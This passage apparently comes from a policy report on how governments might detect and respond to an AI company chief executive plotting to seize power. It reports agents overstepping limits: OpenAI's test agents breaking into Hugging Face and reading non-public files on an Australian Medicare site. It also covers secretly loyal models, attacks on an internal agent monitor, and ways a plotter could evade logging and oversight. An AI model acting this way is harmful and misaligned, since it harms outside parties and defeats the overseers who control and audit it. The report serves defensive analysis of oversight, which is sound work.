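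METR is more independent. It takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they generally can't see model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG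 acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

These terms resulted from bargaining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR is the only organisation with this much access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

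OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

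In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi approves of the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three dismissed researchers agree that OpenAI has retreated. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they fulfill its commitments under the White House accord.

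Of these groups, Apollo might notice a plot by the leadership, but it would need luck. It gets access to training data and records of interventions in training, which could reveal an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty. But OpenAI selects the models and checkpoints, and Apollo, like the White House accord, is concerned with models that defy their developers. If an engineer told an Apollo researcher about a plot, Apollo could not publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The researcher could still go to the FBI, since courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids people to report crimes.

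METR's team at Anthropic has a better chance of detecting a plot because its members can use internal tools and talk to staff as colleagues. They might come across an unexplained copy of a model or a block of chips that nobody in research can account for. But the exclusions from their access would help a plotter, who could copy a lawyer into his messages and claim privilege. Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime, but METR, unlike a prosecutor, cannot ask a judge to rule on the claim.

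Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Outside evaluators have still produced useful work. In October and November METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research. It also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An executive who wanted to misuse a model could presumably exploit such weaknesses too, or have the monitoring switched off.

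An evaluator can respond to a bad finding by publishing it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything. They add that bank supervision also began by agreement with the banks and only later became law.

### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners are officials. A bank can't choose them, remove them or negotiate over what they may see, and lying to them is a crime.

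The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Its rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant owners pay most of the agency's costs through compulsory fees but have no say in which inspectors are assigned, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. Workers can also take complaints to the inspectors' office. If officials with similar powers worked inside AI companies, an engineer could report suspicions to someone on site.

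The results in nuclear plants have been mixed. In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that control-room operators at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, were sleeping on duty, and it closed the plant within a week. Twenty years later it received a tip that guards at the same plant were sleeping, but it passed the complaint to the owner, which found no evidence. A guard then filmed his sleeping colleagues, and a television station broadcast the video.

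At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining. A review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that its inspectors had known of symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging, and had not pursued them. The company had given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. The NRC had also let the plant run for several weeks past a proposed shutdown date, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner money.

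Bank examiners had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had not done more. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly at the New York Fed, who described a culture in which examiners looked for consensus, feared contradicting their superiors and deferred to the bankers they supervised. One interviewee had seen new colleagues adopt the banks' point of view within three weeks. Beim recommended hiring more expert and outspoken examiners.

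Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011, was one of the experts. The New York Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the firm had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her when she refused, seven months after she started. The New York Fed denies that this was the reason. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In one recording a senior official calls a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". His team then raises it gently with the bank, and afterwards an examiner worries that pushing harder would discourage Goldman from volunteering information.

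That worry is understandable, since examiners learn more from cooperative bankers, even when they can legally demand documents. Evaluators at AI companies have more reason to worry, because they have no legal power to demand anything. Segarra also lost her lawsuit. The judge found that the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was not a law or regulation, so the statute protecting bank examiners did not cover her.

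Larger teams of embedded officials don't solve the problem alone. The New York Times counted about 110 federal examiners inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none were stationed in the office that lost some $6 billion on derivatives that year. A Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination of that office in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried it out. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank also saw serious weaknesses but didn't force the bank to fix them before it failed in 2023.

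In most of these cases, the officials had the information or could easily have got it. They didn't pursue it because they relied on the company's explanations, worried about the cost of acting or feared for their standing with colleagues. Officials inside an AI company would face the same pressures, and some might hope to work there one day. A secret plot would also be harder to spot than a rusting reactor or a missing policy.

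### The listening device at OpenAI

The FBI can act quickly when an AI company is the victim. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that someone had installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

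The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, nine days after the discovery, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. He has not been convicted. According to Asianet Newsable, Jay Clayton presented the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake the United States in AI, but did not claim a foreign state was behind it. OpenAI fired Alfozan and praised the FBI for having "moved quickly", according to Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026).

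Much of that speed came from OpenAI's help. Its staff found the device, established when it had appeared and had the camera footage. Agents don't need a warrant when a building's owner lets them search it and hands over recordings. The crime was also obvious, because an encrypted recorder hidden behind a television has no likely innocent explanation.

If the company's leaders were the suspects, they would control the building, the cameras and the logs, and its lawyers and security staff would report to them. Agents would need a subpoena or, if they had as much evidence as a wiretap requires, a search warrant. A subpoena to the company would warn the suspects. Agents could instead go to its cloud or email provider, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the company, but this works only for data the company keeps with someone else. Agents would also have to explain why running an unmonitored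 model or a private team of engineers was a crime. Those who had come to know the executives as victims of espionage might find it hard to see them as suspects.

Investigators of a plot would most want to listen in on the conference room in the OpenAI case, where executives discussed strategy, unreleased research and dealings with the government. An employee who hid a recorder there would be committing the offence prosecutors charged Alfozan with, even if he did it to expose a crime. Federal law allows a participant in a conversation to record it for the FBI without a wiretap order, but the bureau would need the help of one of the few people the chief executive invites into the room.

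## How states detect coup plots and protect themselves against coups

No government has had to uncover a plot by the head of an AI company, so nobody can measure how well officials would do it. Governments have long experience with military plots, and political scientists have studied why those plots fail. Some of the lessons apply to a company, but many depend on plotters needing other people's help.

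### Coup attempts since 1950

Coup plotters who act openly succeed about half the time. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed because the plotters removed President Gorbachev for only three days.

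Few countries have a coup attempt in any given year. *Coups and Regimes*, a working paper that uses a later version of the same data, counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or about four a year for every 100 countries. The totals will change again, since Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and have announced substantial revisions.

The risk of a coup also varies widely between countries. Only 12 of the 457 attempts took place in Europe, while allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers and five failed ones in Africa between 2020 and December 2025. The political scientist Naunihal Singh attributes countries' vulnerability to recent successful coups, low economic development and a regime that is neither very democratic nor very authoritarian, according to Inkstick's *When Putsch Comes to Shove Part I*. By those criteria,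 an ordinary military coup in the United States is very unlikely, but these factors are of little use for predicting what a company might do.

In *Seizing Power*, Singh examined 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer backs the side he expects the others to back, because few want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side. The stronger or more popular side therefore doesn't necessarily win. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters have often seized the main radio station to convince the rest of the military that almost everybody has joined and that resistance is minor. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", and that he found a high correlation between the plotters' rank and their success.

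A chief executive has no rank or colleagues in the military. He could try to create a false impression of support, as in the hacked AI adviser scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe. Soldiers hesitate because they have to guess what other soldiers will do, so he could also avoid this coordination game by using autonomous weapons that simply obey their controller.

The success rate of one half applies only to attempts that reached open action. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because they often go unreported and governments invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. For example, they exclude an alleged plot in Haiti in October 2000, when the government arrested eight senior police officers, because nobody had tried to take power.

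The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes foiled plots. It records 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The plotters took power in 54 per cent of cases if we leave out the conspiracies, and in 41 per cent if we include them. But the Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event, and a plot that police quietly broke up or that the plotters abandoned probably appears on no list. We therefore cannot use these records to work out what share of plots governments detect.

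We can learn little from data on coups about plotters from outside the state. Powell and Thyne count only coups by people within the state apparatus, so a company's takeover of a country would not be in their data. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 and found that civilians led few of them.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the afternoon of 15 July 2016, an army helicopter pilot went to the headquarters of Turkey's intelligence agency in Ankara and reported that other officers planned to kidnap the agency's head, Hakan Fidan, that night.

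Officials took the pilot seriously but did not know whether he had described a kidnapping or part of something bigger. At about six in the evening, Fidan went to see the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, who closed the airspace to military aircraft and ordered tanks to stay in their barracks. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan later said he first heard of the trouble from his brother-in-law. Accounts of who knew what that evening still differ.

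According to Turkish prosecutors, the plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m. but moved the start to 8:30 the previous evening when they realised that the general staff was on the alert. Soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul at around 10 p.m., while the streets were still busy. Aircraft bombed the parliament and rebels took Akar prisoner, but the team sent to seize Erdoğan reached his holiday hotel after he had left.

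Erdoğan's escape probably mattered a good deal. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, Matthews (2025) found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed. Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk through a presenter's phone and called people into the streets. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says the plotters had failed to shut the channel down in time. He also thinks they hurt their credibility by having a newscaster read an anonymous statement. The coup had collapsed by morning, after about 250 people other than the plotters had died.

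A recruit revealed this plot roughly twelve hours before its planned start at three in the morning. His warning did not prevent the coup attempt, because officials spent much of the afternoon and evening working out what it meant. But it forced the plotters to act early, before some of their units were ready. Nobody can know whether they would have succeeded if they had started on schedule.

Before the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's long-term surveillance had identified suspects but had not uncovered the plan. The government blames the attempt on followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement until his death in 2024. Months before the attempt, the intelligence agency had obtained data from ByLock, a messaging app that it says his followers used, and had identified tens of thousands of users. Many officers under suspicion expected to lose their posts at the armed forces' annual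 promotions meeting in August, and waiting until then to remove them probably made the plotters hurry.

### Germany, December 2022

On 7 December 2022, about 3,000 German police officers searched more than 130 properties and arrested 25 people. Prosecutors accused them of belonging to or supporting a group that wanted to storm the parliament, arrest politicians and install a government under Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss, a property developer from an old noble family. Many members believed that the modern German state is illegitimate, a view common in the Reichsbürger movement. The defendants included a former commander of a paratroop battalion and a serving judge who had sat in parliament. Their trials began in 2024.

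Prosecutors say the group had formed by the end of November 2021, about a year before the raids. Investigators found it partly through their inquiry into another group, which planned to kidnap the health minister. They then tapped phones and followed suspects for months. The police could choose when to carry out the raids because the group had not yet fixed a date for its attack.

Several things exposed the plot, most of them because the group needed people. It planned more than 280 armed local companies, which would have required thousands of members, and it tried to recruit soldiers and police officers. It asked people to sign confidentiality agreements, which left investigators a paper trail. Prosecutors say the group had access to about 380 firearms and at least 148,000 rounds of ammunition, and had raised roughly €500,000. Investigators then used the phone taps to connect the people,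 the weapons and the money.

German law also made early arrests easier. Forming a terrorist organisation is itself a crime, so the police did not have to wait for violence. Germany has a domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, whose job includes watching groups that want to overturn the democratic order.

The case is weaker evidence than the scale of the raids suggests. The suspects were careless, and few observers thought they could have held power for a day. Several news organisations knew about the raids in advance and had cameras waiting outside some of the addresses. A chief executive with friends in the government would be at least as likely to hear of a raid in advance as journalists were.

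### Coup-proofing

Besides trying to detect plots, rulers who fear their own armies try to make coups harder to organise or less likely to succeed. James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation described this practice, known as coup-proofing, in a 1999 article on Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The three governments gave sensitive commands to people tied to the ruler by family, ethnicity or religion. They also built a second armed force beside the regular army. In Saudi Arabia this was the National Guard, which was recruited largely from loyal tribes and was outside the Defence Ministry's chain of command. Each government ran several security agencies that spied on the army and on each other, encouraged professional skill among regular officers, and funded all these measures generously.

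All three regimes had survived for decades when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein later fell to a foreign invasion and Bashar al-Assad to rebels, neither to a coup. But a study of only rulers who survived cannot show that these methods kept them in power, since rulers who fell may have used the same ones.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin tried to correct for this by including failed coups. She studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps several separate armed forces so that no single one can take power alone. According to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She also examined sixteen coup attempts in detail, twelve of which failed.

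De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer attempts. Her cases suggest that counterbalancing works mostly because soldiers in the other forces resist the coup, rather than because separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, members of a presidential guard or militarised police force have good reason to fight for the existing ruler, because a new one who came to power through the army may disband their force.

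Counterbalancing also has risks. In the year after a ruler creates a new security force, the odds of a coup attempt go up, probably because the regular army resents its rival. De Bruin could not rule out the alternative explanation that rulers create new forces when they already fear a coup. The odds rose after the creation of popular militias and intelligence services, but not presidential guards or militarised police. Armed counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. A counterweight can also turn on the ruler, as the Wagner mercenaries did in Russia in 2023.

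De Bruin notes that her book covers military coups in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Her findings can suggest what to look for if a company tries to seize power, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating the size of any effect.

### The same methods in an AI company

Coup-proofing is designed for a ruler who wants to stop the plot. In a company, the leader may be the one plotting, so the measures work only if someone the leader can't overrule controls them.

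#### Informers

Turkey's warning came from an informer, and police can also recruit informers. The FBI could ask an engineer at each company to report anything suspicious. How much this would help depends on how many people the plot needs. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If only four know, it is about 19 per cent. The real chance with four is probably lower, because an executive would pick friends.

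If companies discovered that the government was recruiting their engineers as standing informers, they might also volunteer less information, and employees might become more wary of officials. A well-publicised reporting channel with rewards for tips would do less damage, and staff in any team could use it.

#### Surveillance

In an AI company, monitoring the computers may be more useful than listening to people, as German investigators did. A record of who ran which model, with what instructions and on how many chips, would cover much of a plot that relied on AI, and would intrude less on staff than tapping their phones. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies make their information security robust even against senior executives. An auditor or the cloud provider could keep a copy of the record out of the chief executive's reach. The government would need the company's agreement,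 a new law or a court order to read it.

#### Rotation of staff

Many rulers move commanders between posts so that none of them builds up a personal following. Banks do something similar to detect fraud. American regulators recommend that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave every year, because fraud often comes to light when a colleague has to do their work.

An AI company could rotate the people who control training runs and access to model weights, so that a newcomer might ask, for example, why one cluster has no logs. But in most companies the chief executive decides who moves, and could use rotation to remove engineers who ask awkward questions. To prevent this, the board or an outside evaluator would have to approve the changes. Rotation also wouldn't help with AI staff, because every copy of a secretly loyal model has the same loyalty.

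#### Rival forces

The closest equivalent to a counterweight is a rival AI company. Its leaders would lose a great deal if a competitor took over the state, so they have the kind of motive to resist that De Bruin found among presidential guards. They also understand the technology and hear gossip from staff who change jobs. But rival companies also have an interest in making each other look dangerous, so officials could not simply trust their warnings.

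The government could also build its own capacity, for example by giving the NSA models and experts able to defend against a company's best systems. The comparison with De Bruin's work suggests that the most dangerous period might come just after the government announces such plans. A chief executive who already wants more power and learns that the state will be able to stop him in a year has a reason to act before then. Turkey's officers seem to have reasoned that way about August. Officials would do better to introduce the strongest controls without long notice, or at least to increase scrutiny during the notice period.

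#### Several AI suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI systems from several providers and let no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. The Pentagon already buys models from more than one company. With four suppliers, a secret loyalty in one supplier's model would affect perhaps a quarter of the systems.

A quarter of the systems may still be too much for one supplier, since small forces have carried out coups when the rest of the army stayed out. The other three suppliers' systems would help only if they resisted, and counterbalancing also depended on resistance in De Bruin's cases. Soldiers resist because they want to keep their jobs and their lives, but an autonomous system has to be instructed to resist. Those instructions could cause two fleets to start shooting at each other without any plot, if a fault in one looks like treachery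 to the other.

Suppliers can also be less independent than they appear. Two companies may rent the same cloud, train on each other's outputs or use the same software to deliver updates. A buyer who wants suppliers to act as counterweights to one another would have to check these connections as well as the number of contracts.

### What AI would hide

The signals that exposed the plots in Turkey and Germany came mostly from people. If AI systems did much of the plotters' work, some of these signals would disappear and others would change form.

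| Signal | In Turkey or Germany | If AI systems did the work |
|---|---|---|
| A recruit who talks | A pilot warned the Turkish intelligence agency | Missing wherever AI replaces the recruit; aides, builders and suppliers could still talk |
| Approaches to soldiers and police | The German group tried to recruit them | Missing if the plan relies on hacking or robots |
| Messages between plotters | German police tapped phones | Fewer messages between people; instructions to AI models remain, if the company logs them |
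| Weapons | About 380 firearms | Orders for robots, drones and parts, which can pass for ordinary business |
| Money | About €500,000 | Much larger sums, but easy to lose in a budget of billions |
| The first open move | Soldiers on the bridges | A cyberattack may show only its effects |

Plotting with an AI model could also leave better evidence than plotting with people, whose private conversations may go unrecorded. A chief executive who plans with a model has to type or say what he wants, and the system may save every word. Investigators who obtained the logs would then have something close to a transcript of the plot. A careful plotter would turn the logging off, but somebody would have to do that, and the gap in the records would also be a clue.

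AI models could also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies include rules against assisting with coups in the documents that set out how their models should behave, and have the models that do AI research refuse to help anyone get round security or insert secret loyalties. An executive who wanted help would then have to retrain a model or obtain a copy without these rules, and staff might notice either step. This protection weakens as AI takes over the research, because a model the executive has already corrupted could do the retraining.

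Physical signs would last longest, because a private army needs buildings, batteries and motors. Hacking would also still leave traces on the victims' computers. An executive who uses AI mainly to plan, persuade and gain influence would leave neither kind of evidence, and might not yet have broken any law.

### What the FBI needs before it investigates

American police and prosecutors cannot simply copy the German operation. In 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued guidelines that set out three levels of FBI activity, each with its own threshold.

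- An *assessment* needs no evidence of wrongdoing, only a proper purpose such as preventing crime. Agents may read public material, interview people, use informants and watch someone in public.
- A *preliminary investigation* needs information or an allegation that a federal crime or a national security threat may exist. It lasts six months, though supervisors can extend it. Agents may use any lawful method except wiretaps and searches that need a warrant.
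- A *full investigation* needs an "articulable factual basis" that reasonably indicates such a crime or threat. Agents may use every lawful method, including wiretaps and searches, if a judge agrees.

A credible tip from an engineer would probably justify a preliminary investigation, while a run of unexplained chip purchases could justify only an assessment. The guidelines' definition of a national security threat mainly covers foreign spying, international terrorism and similar dangers, so agents would usually have to treat a domestic plot as a suspected crime. They may not investigate someone solely for speech or other activity that the Constitution protects, such as a chief executive lobbying, giving money to candidates or arguing in public that AI companies would govern better than Congress.

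A wiretap order requires probable cause, and the suspected crime must be on a list in the statute. The list includes seditious conspiracy, which covers plans to overthrow the government by force, and serious computer hacking. The judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or would be too dangerous. Each order lasts up to 30 days.

Seditious conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. An AI model is not a person in law, so an executive who planned a coup with only his AI models would probably not be committing that crime. He would commit other crimes as soon as he hacked a government computer or, in most cases, tried to. Conspiracy law lets the police step in before a plot becomes an attack, but they would lose that advantage against a plotter with no human accomplices.

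Foreign-intelligence agencies face stricter limits. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any police powers or internal security functions. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government needs a special court's approval to target an American's communications for intelligence purposes. The court must find probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, which a chief executive with a purely domestic plot would not be. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected the government's claim that national security allowed it to wiretap domestic groups without a warrant.

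Congress and the Justice Department tightened the rules on domestic surveillance after a Senate committee led by Frank Church reported in 1976 that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had spied on civil rights leaders, anti-war protesters and other Americans. A president who could watch the heads of AI companies without evidence could use the same power against people who fund his opponents.

The limits still allow some surveillance. If the executive secretly sought help from a foreign government, as some of the German suspects allegedly did from Russia, the court could approve surveillance of him. The NSA might also overhear him while lawfully listening to a foreigner, and it can pass evidence of a crime to the FBI. Jay Clayton's role as Director of National Intelligence also covers the FBI's intelligence work, so he is well placed to combine such information, but he can't order the NSA or the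 CIA to look for it among Americans.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even with good sources, officials would have to judge how likely a warning sign is to indicate a plot. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A company-year is one company observed for one year. Suppose that 1 company-year in 1,000 contains a plot, and that a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of company-years with a plot and 5 per cent of those without one. In 100,000 company-years, the results would be as follows.

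| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No plot | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 per cent, are right. An alarm still raises the probability of a plot almost eighteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, but innocent years are so much more common than years with a plot that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. A government watching six companies would get a false alarm about every three years and face a real plot about once in 170 years. An official who served for four years would probably see one alarm, and it would almost certainly be false.

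Turkey's use of data from the ByLock messaging app shows how a search for coup plotters can wrongly implicate people. Prosecutors treated use of the app as strong evidence of membership of Gülen's organisation. In December 2017 they admitted that other software had sent more than 11,000 phone users to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the rights of a teacher convicted mainly for using the app.

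Officials should therefore look for signs that innocent companies rarely show. If a sign appeared in 0.5 per cent of years without a plot instead of 5 per cent, an alarm would be right about 15 per cent of the time. If the rate stayed at 5 per cent, catching every plot instead of 90 per cent of them would make an alarm right only about 2 per cent of the time. An unlogged copy of the strongest model that only the chief executive can use is a much better sign than a large robotics order, which many honest firms place.

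A second independent sign as strong as the first raises the probability of a plot to about 24 per cent, and a third raises it to about 85 per cent. But signs are often connected. An honest company that is racing to build robots may borrow heavily, buy factories and keep its best model to itself, all for the same commercial reason. Together, those three signs may be only slightly stronger evidence of a plot than one of them alone. A tip from an engineer and an intrusion that a defence contractor discovers are more likely to be independent.

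The calculation depends heavily on the assumed rate of plots. An alarm would be right about 15 per cent of the time if there were a plot in 1 company-year in 100, but less than 0.2 per cent of the time if there were one in 10,000. The coup data don't show which rate is closer to the truth, because they cover countries, not companies. Plotters would also try to avoid any warning signs they knew about. If the sign appeared in only 30 per cent of plots, an alarm would be right 0.6 per cent of the time, and most plots would raise no alarm.

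A probability of 1.8 per cent can still justify action, depending on how much harm the action would do. It means about 55 false alarms for every true one, so a response that would stop a real plot is worthwhile if missing a plot would be more than about 55 times as bad as responding to an innocent company. A few discreet interviews or a request for access logs would easily meet that condition. Shutting down a company's data centres for a month might not, and arresting its leaders on the basis of one sign would be illegal anyway.

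The FBI's levels of investigation fit this reasoning quite well. One ambiguous sign would justify an assessment, and a credible allegation on top of it would justify a preliminary investigation. But a chief executive who learns of the first interviews can speed up his plans, as the Turkish officers did. Officials would do well to decide in advance which records they would secure before anyone in the company knew of the inquiry.

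If false alarms are frequent, officials may stop checking them and miss a real plot. A government could also use a false alarm as an excuse to punish a company. Powell and Thyne left plots out of their data on coups partly because rulers invent them, and a president who could wait for the next false alarm would not need to invent one.

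## How quickly governments react to a crisis inside a company

Officials need time to check whether an alarm is false, and a plotter can use that time. A government's reaction has four stages:

- *Detection* lasts from the first sign of trouble until an official hears of it.
- *Recognition* lasts until officials understand what the sign means.
- *Decision* lasts until someone with authority chooses a response.
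- *Action* lasts until the response takes effect.

Call the lengths of these stages *d*, *r*, *c* and *a*, and let *w* be the time from the first sign to the point of no return. The state can stop the plot only if

*d* + *r* + *c* + *a* < *w*

If *w* is 90 days, a government that hears of a plot on the first day but argues about it for three months fails, as does one that hears nothing for three months. The stages can overlap a little, since the police may prepare a raid before anyone approves it, so adding up their lengths slightly overstates the delay.

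Nobody knows how long *w* would be for a company's power grab, but recent cases show how long the stages can take.

| Case | First sign | Officials hear of it | Officials know what it is | Official response | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank | November 2021 | November 2021 | August 2022 | Closure on 10 March 2023 | About 16 months |
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | Same day | Same day | Closure on 10 March, guarantee for depositors on 12 March | 1 to 3 days |
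| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July | 21 July | Senate inquiry in early September | About 8 weeks |
| Medicare portal in Australia | 18 June 2026 | 10 September | 15 September | Portal offline on 15 September | 89 days |
| Anthropic's visa applications | May 2026 | 8 October | 8 October | White House warning on 9 October | More than 4 months |
| Release of a frontier model | June 2026 | Same day | Within 3 days | Export order | 3 days |

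Of these responses, only the bank closure and the export order forced a company to do anything, so the other totals understate how long a government would need to restrain an unwilling company.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was one of the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to technology start-ups and held their cash. In November 2021 Federal Reserve examiners criticised the bank's planning for a shortage of cash, and in August 2022 they started to prepare an enforcement action. They had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

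On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

Most of the deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. Over the weekend the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) judged that leaving them unprotected would probably cause more bank runs, and the Treasury Secretary agreed, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). On Sunday evening they announced that all depositors would get their money.

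The Federal Reserve (2023) then published a review of its own conduct, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. It found that supervisors had not fully appreciated Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix those they found. Barr said supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023). Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising them. According to KQED, the review also blamed 2019 rule changes that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny.

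The FDIC was slow to act on Signature Bank, which regulators closed on 12 March 2023. FDIC staff considered tougher measures in 2022, but these would not have taken effect until the second quarter of 2023, according to *March 2023 Bank Failures*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDIC lowered the bank's rating on 11 March, the day before it closed.

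These supervisors could demand any document, so they detected the problems almost immediately. They spent the 16 months working out how serious the problems were and what to do about them. The weekend rescue was much faster, partly because the run made it obvious what was happening and partly because the law already specified who could approve an emergency guarantee. The FDIC also routinely closes failed banks, while no American agency has practice taking control of an AI company.

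### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

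OpenAI traced the attack itself, nine days after it began. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. Officials may have talked to OpenAI privately that month, but their public response took longer. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and the FTC demanded records in October.

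If OpenAI's leaders had ordered the attack, the FBI would have had to trace the agents without the company's help, which could easily have taken longer than nine days.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

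1. The agent got in on 18 June, when it was already early on 19 June in Australia.
2. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs.
3. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It used an address where members of the public report security flaws.
4. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later, in their daily check of the inbox.
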